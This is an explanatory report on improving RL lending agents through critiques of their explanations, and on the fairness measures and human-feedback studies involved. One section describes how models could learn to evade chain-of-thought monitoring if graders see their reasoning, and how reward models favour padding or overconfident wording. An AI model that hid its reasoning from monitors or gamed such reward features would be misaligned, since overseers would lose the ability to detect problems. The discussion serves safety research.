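A developer can also act on an explanation without rewarding the system for better explanations. For example, He and colleagues used RewardExplainer, which they trained to explain reward models, to look for features that raise an answer's score without improving its substance. For one reward model they found six, including padding and overconfident wording. They then took pairs of answers that people had already compared, added one of these features to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model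 to keep preferring the answer people had chosen.

This raised that model's score on a benchmark of such weaknesses from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain didn't depend on the explanations. Still, the approach would suit the bank. If an explanation mentions postcode, the bank can train the agent on pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode and reserve later explanations for testing.

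### Whether graders should see the reasoning

Developers of large language models face this choice when they set up automated graders, the programs that score a model's work during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, gives initial guidelines for reinforcement learning runs. One is that graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, to prevent the model from evading monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

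The guideline is a recommendation, and OpenAI hasn't always followed it. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, assesses OpenAI's report that graders had seen the reasoning in some training of recent models. OpenAI became less concerned about those particular incidents after investigating them, and Redwood mostly agreed with its analysis. OpenAI still aims to avoid grading the reasoning.

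The argument for this policy is that reasoning is more valuable as evidence than as a target for training. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, say that monitoring models' reasoning has proven effective for detecting misbehaviour but may be fragile under different training procedures. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Reasoning can be useful to a monitor without being perfectly faithful. If a lending model mentioned postcode in 70% of the decisions that postcode changed, someone who read its reasoning for a few hundred of those decisions would soon discover the problem. Developers would find it hard to notice the loss of this evidence, since the reasoning is one of the main places they would look for signs of trouble. Graders can still score answers and actions without seeing the reasoning.

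The policy is most limiting when the goal concerns the reasons themselves. On the lending records, for example, a grader that sees only decisions can't favour the income rule. The bank could invent applicants for whom the two rules disagree, but this would test only features it has thought of. Process supervision in mathematics is another argument against a blanket ban, because training on people's judgements of individual steps produced models with fewer faulty steps.

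There is little evidence on how much harm grading an agent's reasoning does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at current frontier scales doesn't appear to meaningfully reduce *monitorability*, which is how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as deception. But that finding is about reinforcement learning in general, and OpenAI's policy is not to show graders the reasoning, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if they routinely saw it. The cases where graders saw it by accident are more relevant, but they are few and a weak basis for making the practice routine. OpenAI has released datasets and code for its monitorability tests, so other developers could measure the effect of their own training methods.

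A compromise is to grade a summary that the model writes for its readers and leave its reasoning ungraded. In the earlier experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues, this worked about as well as grading the answer. In a bank, the officer's criticisms of the summary could count toward the reward, while a separate monitor compared the summary with the reasoning and reported only to people. This comparison would be essential because a summary can omit postcode as easily as an answer can omit a hint.

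### Changing the cited factor

The most direct check on an explanation is to change the factor it cites and see whether the decision changes. RewardExplainer's add-and-remove tests do this for reward models. Across the three reward models and three trained explainers that He and colleagues tried, 38% to 48% of explanations passed both tests. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, a quarter would pass. With an older method that picks reasons from a fixed list, 19% to 23% passed.

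The explanations did much better on an easier test, in which a language model read an explanation and chose which of two answers fitted it better. With explanations from the explainer that had reached 48%, the model chose the higher-scoring answer 92% of the time. An explanation can evidently describe a real difference between two answers without identifying why one scored higher.

It is difficult to change only one thing in a text. One explanation He and colleagues tested was that the reward model favours answers that respond directly before giving context. The question was "Why can cattle fly?", and the lower-scoring answer was muddled and said cattle have wings. To make it more direct, the program put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. But the edit also made the answer clearer and more accurate, so the rise may have had little to do with directness.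 Two language models rated the program's edits above 9 out of 10 on average for making the intended change and preserving the rest.

A lender's inputs are easier to edit, but the size of the change matters. With the threshold reward, lowering postcode wealth from 0.8 to 0.6 has no effect, and only a change that reaches 0.5 reveals the rule. Changing one feature at a time can also miss a rule that uses several. If an agent denies anyone with a poor postcode or an unpopular branch, it will still deny an applicant with both after the bank changes either one, so each feature will look irrelevant.

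The test also doesn't check factors that the explanation omits. An explanation that cites income may pass because income matters, even if postcode matters more. The bank would also have to vary the omitted features.

### Held-out explanations and separate checks of behaviour

If the bank does train on critiques, it can keep some explanations out of training and use them for checks. Explanations for new applicants would reveal a correction that works only for the applicants the officer has judged. They wouldn't help with the threshold reward, whose gradient is zero for almost everyone, so the bank should also reserve a different kind of explanation, such as counterfactual cases.

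When the agent writes out its reasoning, the officer can ask it questions that weren't part of training. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions and monitoring the reasoning it produces in response makes it easier to monitor. Its results also suggest that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one while being easier to monitor, though it needs more computation per answer.

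A handful of reserved cases is too few. If explanations are wrong for 5% of applicants and the officer can recognise every error, the officer needs to check 59 random cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the bank keeps adjusting the agent until it passes, the reserved cases in effect become part of the training, and the bank needs new ones.

The bank can check the agent's behaviour without any explanation by running it on pairs of applicants who are identical except for postcode and counting how often the decisions differ. With the threshold reward, every pair with one applicant on each side of 0.5 would get different decisions. But an agent could pass this check and still use the branch as a substitute for postcode, and the bank can vary only the features it thinks of. Explanations are useful here even when they are often unfaithful. If the written reasoning unexpectedly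 mentions an applicant's branch, the bank can vary the branch and see whether the agent's decisions change.

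## Whether criticising explanations makes decisions fairer

Even a completely faithful explanation may not show an operator whether a lender is fair, because most explanations concern a single applicant, while fairness between groups depends on how the lender treats all applicants. People also disagree about what fairness requires, so a critique that makes decisions fairer by one definition can make them less fair by another.

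### Three measures of fairness

*Demographic parity* requires the lender to approve the same share of each group:

P(approve | A) = P(approve | B)

Researchers often report the lower approval rate divided by the higher one, so that 1 means parity. This measure does not include repayment. As Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) note in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, if one group has fewer qualified members, a decision-maker can reach parity by selecting unqualified people from it.

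The *average odds difference* compares like with like:

AOD = ½(|TPR_A − TPR_B| + |FPR_A − FPR_B|)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the lender's approval rate among applicants who would repay, and the false positive rate (FPR) is its approval rate among applicants who would default. The measure is 0 when both rates are equal across the groups. Some versions keep the signs of the two differences, so opposite gaps can cancel out. A bank will struggle to calculate the measure because it doesn't know which rejected applicants would have repaid.

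*Counterfactual fairness* concerns one person at a time:

P(Ŷ_{G←b} = 1 | X = x, G = a) = P(Ŷ_{G←a} = 1 | X = x, G = a)

Here Ŷ = 1 means approval, x stands for the applicant's features and a for their group. G←b means that we imagine the same person had belonged to group b, along with everything that would have followed from it, such as a different school or salary. Calculating this requires a theory of what causes what. A simpler substitute, the flip test, changes only the group label in the record and checks whether the decision changes. Any agent that never reads the label passes this test, even if it relies on a proxy for group such as postcode.

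### Two lending rules

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups. Their chance of repaying depends only on their income, but group A has higher incomes:

| Income band | Share who repay | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest | 98% | 450 | 200 |
| Upper middle | 94% | 150 | 100 |
| Lower middle | 90% | 100 | 150 |
| Lowest | 80% | 300 | 550 |

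For the earlier loan of 10,000 at 10% interest, lending is profitable if the repayment rate is above about 91%. An agent that maximises profit therefore sets one income threshold and approves the top two bands. It approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B.

Every explanation cites income and nothing else. An operator who reads all 2,000 explanations and thinks income is a fair reason will accept each of them, and the gap of 30 percentage points will remain. The explanations are true, but they lack information that the operator needs, as the formula for a group's approval rate makes clear:

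rate_g = Σₓ d_g(x) · π(approve | x, g)

The policy π gives the probability of approving an applicant with features x, and d_g(x) is the share of group g's applicants who have those features. An explanation of one decision describes π at a single x. A readable decision tree describes π for every x, but the operator still needs d_g to compare the groups' approval rates, because the same income threshold would approve equal shares of both groups if they had the same income distribution. This is why PASTEL's loan illustration gives a fairness score to each whole policy.

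Now suppose the agent uses separate thresholds, approving only the highest income band in group A but the top three in group B, which comes to 45% of each group. If it approves someone in group B with a lower-middle income, an accurate explanation has to mention the group, since the agent would deny someone in group A with the same income. An operator who believes group membership should never count will reject that reason.

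If training then stops the agent from using group membership, the agent must apply the same threshold to everyone. The most profitable single threshold is the original one. If the agent instead ignores profit and keeps the total at 900 loans, it approves 600 people from group A and 300 from group B. Either way, the operator's critique restores the 30-point gap.

| Measure | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
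| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved in group A | 60% | 45% |
| Approved in group B | 30% | 45% |
| Lower approval rate ÷ higher | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Average odds difference | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Decisions that survive the flip test | 100% | 75% |
| Profit | 592,000 | 526,000 |

An operator who accepts "income" as a reason but rejects "group B" is defending equal treatment, the view that people with the same income should get the same answer. An operator can also defend equal outcomes by accepting the group as a reason and objecting to a single income threshold for everyone, even though each reason based on that threshold looks harmless. A program that learns only from feedback on individual explanations will tend to favour equal treatment, because a gap in outcomes between groups never appears as a reason.

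Counterfactual fairness could support either operator. If employers discriminate against group B, an applicant from group A with an upper-middle income might have had a lower-middle income as a member of group B. The single threshold would then have denied them, so it passes the flip test but fails counterfactual fairness.

Some definitions of fairness do apply to individual decisions. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) describes one by Jabbari and colleagues, under which an agent may not be more likely to choose one action than another unless that action has a higher long-term value. If the lender could fund only one of two applicants, an explanation that gave the true long-term value of each choice would be enough to check this. If value meant profit, the lender would break the rule by favouring a lower-middle-income applicant from group B over an upper-middle-income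 applicant from group A.

### When decisions affect later applicants

A classifier that makes one round of decisions faces a fixed mix of applicants. A reinforcement learning agent changes the mix, so the approval rate needs a time index:

rate_{g,t}(π) = Σₓ d^π_{g,t}(x) · π(approve | x, g)

The d has a superscript π because earlier decisions affect who applies at time t and how well off they are. Two policies that approve equal shares today can therefore produce very different gaps in ten years.

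Equal approval rates can even harm the poorer group. Suppose a repaid loan adds 10 points to a borrower's credit score and a default subtracts 150. The separate thresholds give loans to 150 more people in group B, 90% of whom repay. Their scores change by 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −6 points on average, which makes their next loan harder to get. If repayment added 20 points, the average change would be +3. An operator can't tell from the reason for a single approval which average is closer to the truth.

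*Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that one-off fairness constraints that ignore such feedback can harm groups. It also describes a more encouraging hiring study, in which Li and colleagues used job applications to a Fortune 500 firm to compare ways of choosing whom to interview. Supervised learning, which tends to favour groups with a proven record, improved hiring rates but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. A simple form of reinforcement learning also improved hiring rates and more than doubled those applicants' share.

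The reinforcement learning method adds a bonus to the scores of candidates whose prospects are uncertain, so that the firm learns about kinds of applicants it has rarely interviewed. An accurate explanation for some interviews would therefore be "we know little about applicants like this one". Many operators would probably reject that as a reason, and training on their objections would remove the exploration that had widened access.

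### People who changed a loan model's weights

Two papers about loan models provide the most direct evidence on whether people's critiques improve fairness. Both models were classifiers, so their decisions did not affect later applicants.

*Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues, 2021) analysed feedback from 388 people, who needed no knowledge of lending or AI. The model was trained on 700 real loan decisions and used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. It approved foreigners at 0.718 times the rate of citizens. The researchers took 0.8 as the lowest fair ratio, a threshold they attribute to US law. The ratio in the original data was 0.854, so the unfairness arose in training.

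Participants explored 300 applications for 20 minutes. The interface showed each decision with the model's confidence, a bar chart of the feature weights and a plot of similar applicants. It also showed the model's approval rate for each value of a feature, such as citizen or foreigner. Participants could mark a decision as fair or unfair and drag the bars to change the weights.

In all, 230 people changed weights, on an average of 3.71 applications each. Nakao and colleagues averaged the suggested weights for each application and used them to score it again, which raised the approval ratio from 0.718 to 0.814. They didn't use the fair and unfair marks in this calculation, so the improvement came from rationale feedback alone. But they measured it on the 300 applications that people had inspected, so the result doesn't show how the corrections would affect new applicants.

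Individual results were much less reassuring. When the researchers built a separate model from each person's average weights, 115 people had improved the ratio, to 0.91 on average, and the other 115 had made it worse, to 0.63 on average. The two groups differed in the weight they gave to credit risk, type of loan and whether the applicant had a joint mortgage, but not significantly in the weight they gave to nationality (p = 0.27). People could therefore change the treatment of foreigners considerably without disagreeing about nationality, and their critiques of that feature alone would not have shown whose feedback made the model fairer.

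A higher ratio also doesn't show whether foreigners gained approvals or citizens lost them. If the model had approved 50% of citizens and 35.9% of foreigners, the ratio could have reached 0.814 either by raising approvals of foreigners to 40.7% or by cutting approvals of citizens to 44.1%. There is some reason to suspect that citizens lost approvals, because 57.6% of the 2,637 decisions that participants marked as unfair were approvals of citizens and only 14.4% were denials of foreigners.

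Many participants also had something other than nationality in mind. In a questionnaire, 26% said they had judged fairness by whether the applicant could afford the loan, and 16% mentioned equality of opportunity. Someone who thinks the bank is lending to people who can't repay has a legitimate complaint, but acting on it may widen the gap between groups.

### Retraining on labels and weights

Some of the same researchers later used a more complex model and more measures. In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on a public set of loan applications with 49 features. In the first of two studies, 58 people spent 20 minutes marking decisions as fair or unfair, and 49 of them also changed feature weights. They didn't see how their feedback affected the model.

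The researchers then retrained the model in three ways. The first added every marked application to the training data, with the decision reversed if the participant had called it unfair. The second added only the unfair ones. The third used the applications for which participants had given both a label and weights, and passed the weights to XGBoost. These weights affect how likely XGBoost is to consider each feature when it builds its trees, so halving the weight on gender did not necessarily halve its influence on decisions.

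Taka and colleagues tested the retrained models on 30,000 other applications:

| Measure | Before | All labels | Unfair labels only | Labels and weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 66.1% | 65.0% | 65.5% |
| Approval ratio, gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Approval ratio, marital status | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Approval ratio, age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
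| AOD, gender | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| AOD, marital status | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| AOD, age | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

A higher approval ratio and a lower AOD are better. Most of the changes are in the right direction but tiny. 28 people changed the weight on gender, cutting it by 73% on average, but the approval ratio for gender rose by only 0.01. Other measures got worse, including the Theil index, which measures inequality between individuals and rose by 1% to 7%, depending on the method.

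When the researchers trained a separate model on each person's unfair labels, the labels from about a quarter of participants lowered the approval ratio for gender. Almost everyone's labels improved the average odds difference (AOD) for gender, but most people's worsened it for marital status and age. The participants' own age, gender and ethnicity did not explain these differences.

More participants reweighted car ownership than any other feature. Thirty-nine did so, cutting its weight by 63% on average. They may have thought that owning a car was a poor reason to approve or deny a loan. None of the measures in the table was designed to capture that objection, so a correction that fully addressed it could show no improvement on any of them.

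For the second study, Taka and colleagues gave 66 new participants the information that the first group had lacked. The model retrained after each piece of feedback, graphs showed the new approval ratio and AOD, and participants could undo their last change. They could label a decision unfair, change the weights, or do both. The researchers later pooled everyone's feedback and tested the result on 1,000 applications:

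| Measure | Before | Unfair labels | Unfair labels and weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| Approval ratio, gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Approval ratio, marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Approval ratio, age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| AOD, gender | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| AOD, marital status | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| AOD, age | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Flip test, gender | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
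| Flip test, marital status | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Flip test, age | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Even when people could see the graphs, the model became less fair by gender and age on both group measures, and adding the weights made this considerably worse. Taka and colleagues describe the changes for gender as slight enough that the model still counts as fair, but with the weights the approval ratio fell to 0.78, below the usual threshold of 0.8.

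Pooling the participants' feedback was part of the problem. In models trained on one person's feedback, the AOD for age improved by 5% to 7% on average, while in the pooled models it worsened by 13% to 24%. All participants had seen the applications in the same order, so many of them judged the same ones and sometimes reached opposite verdicts.

The participants may also not have wanted the kind of fairness that the group measures track. Before starting, 31 of the 66 chose the statement that people should be treated the same whether or not the law protects them. Another 25 chose the view that protected groups should not be disproportionately disadvantaged, and nine chose the view that similar people should be treated similarly. The most common view thus matches that of the operator who rejects "group B" as a reason. Results on the flip test, the measure closest to that view, barely changed,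 and the graphs didn't show that test.

These studies come close to comparing outcome feedback with outcome plus rationale feedback, since participants judged decisions through labels and reasons through weights. With weights added, AOD for gender and marital status was better in the first study, but group fairness was worse almost throughout the second. Neither study isolates the effect of adding weights, because the same people gave both kinds of feedback in one session, and time spent on weights left less for labels. The first study's version with weights also used fewer people's answers. Participants in the second study said they had too much information and too little time, and Taka and colleagues recommend allowing at least an hour.

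### Warning people about a biased model

An explanation could report how the model has performed for each group instead of its reasons for a single recommendation. Daish and colleagues tested this with 48 people deciding whether to grant parole. Each participant made decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a graphic showing how biased the model was by ethnicity. Participants' decisions were significantly less biased by both sex and ethnicity with the graphic than when they worked alone, but the improvement over the recommendation without the graphic was marginal.

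Nobody retrained a model in this experiment, and the bias figures came from a random number generator. The results therefore show how people react to a warning, but not whether a warning about a real model would be accurate. The researchers also copied each criminal history across both sexes and both ethnicities, so the groups were equally likely to reoffend. Lenders can't assume that groups are equally likely to repay, and if they aren't, a participant who removes a gap between them may make decisions less fair in another sense.

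Overriding individual decisions also has different effects from retraining. At the lender with separate thresholds, if an officer reverses only the denials caused by the higher threshold for group A, 150 more people get loans and the approval rates become 60% and 45%. If the officer reverses only the approvals allowed by the lower threshold for group B, 150 fewer people get loans and the rates become 45% and 30%. The officer objects to the same reason in both cases.

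### Optimising fairness directly

A developer who can write down a fairness measure doesn't need an operator to infer it from explanations. Besides adding a penalty or a cap during training, a developer can adjust a finished agent. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a welfare function that gives more weight to whoever has least:

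φ(u) = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … , with w₁ > w₂ > … > 0

The values u₍₁₎, u₍₂₎ and so on are the parties' total rewards, sorted from lowest to highest. Suppose two parties have totals of 10 and 2, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and the agent can add 1 to either total. Adding it to the richer party gives 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 11 = 4.7, while adding it to the poorer one gives 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1, so the agent should choose the second party. If the totals were 2 and 10 instead, it should choose the first.

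The fairer action therefore depends on what has happened before, even if the current situation is identical. An explanation that lists only the features of today's applicant omits something essential, and no critique of those features can supply it. Siddique and colleagues solve this by adding the running totals to the state and rewarding each action by how much it raises φ. A second neural network, QFair, learns from recordings of the original agent how much each action is likely to add by the end. The adjusted policy is

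π′(a) ∝ exp(f_base(a) + λ·f_fair(a))

where f_base is the original agent's score for an action, f_fair is QFair's score and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. If the original scores were 0.2 for approving and 0.6 for denying, the agent would approve 40% of the time. With fairness scores of 1 and −1 and λ = 0.5, it would approve 65% of the time.

The researchers tested the method on conserving two species, collecting resources in a maze and harvesting four crops. The parties to be treated fairly were the species, resources and crops, and no people gave feedback. In the species task, the adjusted agents produced the most balanced populations while keeping a competitive total reward. The harvest task was harder, and the table gives its total reward for three standard learning algorithms, with an inequality score in brackets that approaches 1 when nearly all the reward comes from one crop.

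| Algorithm | Original agent | Adjusted agent | Agent trained on the welfare function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 700 (1.00) | 804 (0.88) | 483 (0.28) |
| A2C | 600 (1.00) | 695 (0.92) | 614 (1.00) |
| DQN | 530 (0.95) | 639 (0.93) | 619 (0.87) |

The adjustment raised the total reward every time but hardly helped the worst-off crop, which never averaged more than 0.22. Training on the welfare function made a large difference with PPO, though it reduced the reward considerably, but it made no difference with A2C, so specifying a fairness goal evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will reach it.

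Siddique and colleagues set out to maximise the welfare of the average totals, but their rewards add up to the average welfare of each run. The difference matters for lending. A lender might toss a coin each year and give all 10 units of benefit to one of two groups. Each group then averages 5 units, so the welfare of the averages is 5. With a weight of 0.7 on the worse-off group and 0.3 on the other, the welfare in any one year is only 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3. The coin toss therefore counts as perfectly fair under the first measure but scores lower under the second.

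Direct optimisation has the advantage over critiques of acting on the whole policy's behaviour, including its later effects. But somebody has to choose φ and its weights, and the loan studies suggest that people would disagree about that choice. The two approaches can also conflict. If an agent adjusted in this way made loan decisions, its actual reason for some approvals would be that group B had received less so far, and an operator committed to equal treatment would reject that kind of reason.

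### A comparison that would isolate the effect

None of the experiments described so far tested how people's criticism of a reinforcement learning agent's explanations affects how a group is treated. Reuel and Ma list fairness in learning from human feedback as a gap in the field, and Siddique and colleagues leave interactive human guidance to future work.

A suitable trial would randomly assign operators to two groups and give each operator a separate copy of the same lending agent to train for the same amount of time. One group would judge only the agent's decisions, while the other would also judge the reasons for them. If a verdict on a decision takes 30 seconds and a verdict on both takes 90, an operator in the first group could give 120 verdicts in an hour and one in the second could give 40. If the groups gave equal numbers of verdicts instead, the second would have three times as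 long to think, and any benefit might come from the extra time.

A third group should see the explanations but judge only the decisions. People may judge a decision better after reading the reasons for it, and without this group the researchers couldn't separate that effect from the effect of training on the critiques. They would also have to choose the main measure of fairness in advance and tell operators which kind of fairness to aim for. Otherwise a group that aimed for equal treatment and achieved it could appear to have failed because the study measured equal outcomes.

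A simulator such as the one by Palit and colleagues would suit the trial, because the researchers would know which denied applicants would have repaid and so could calculate the AOD correctly. They should test each trained agent on new applicants over many rounds, since an improvement in the first round could disappear as borrowers' finances changed.

The trial would need a lot of operators. In the study by Nakao and colleagues, the approval ratios of the individual models had a standard deviation of roughly 0.18. If operators varied as much here, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between two groups would require about 210 operators in each group. For a difference of 0.1, each group would need a little over 50.

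The result could still depend on the type of explanation. If the agent uses a single income threshold and explains each case by income, operators would spend time judging its reasons without seeing the gap in approval rates between groups. Some operators should therefore also see each group's approval rate, to test whether critiques work better when the explanation shows the problem.
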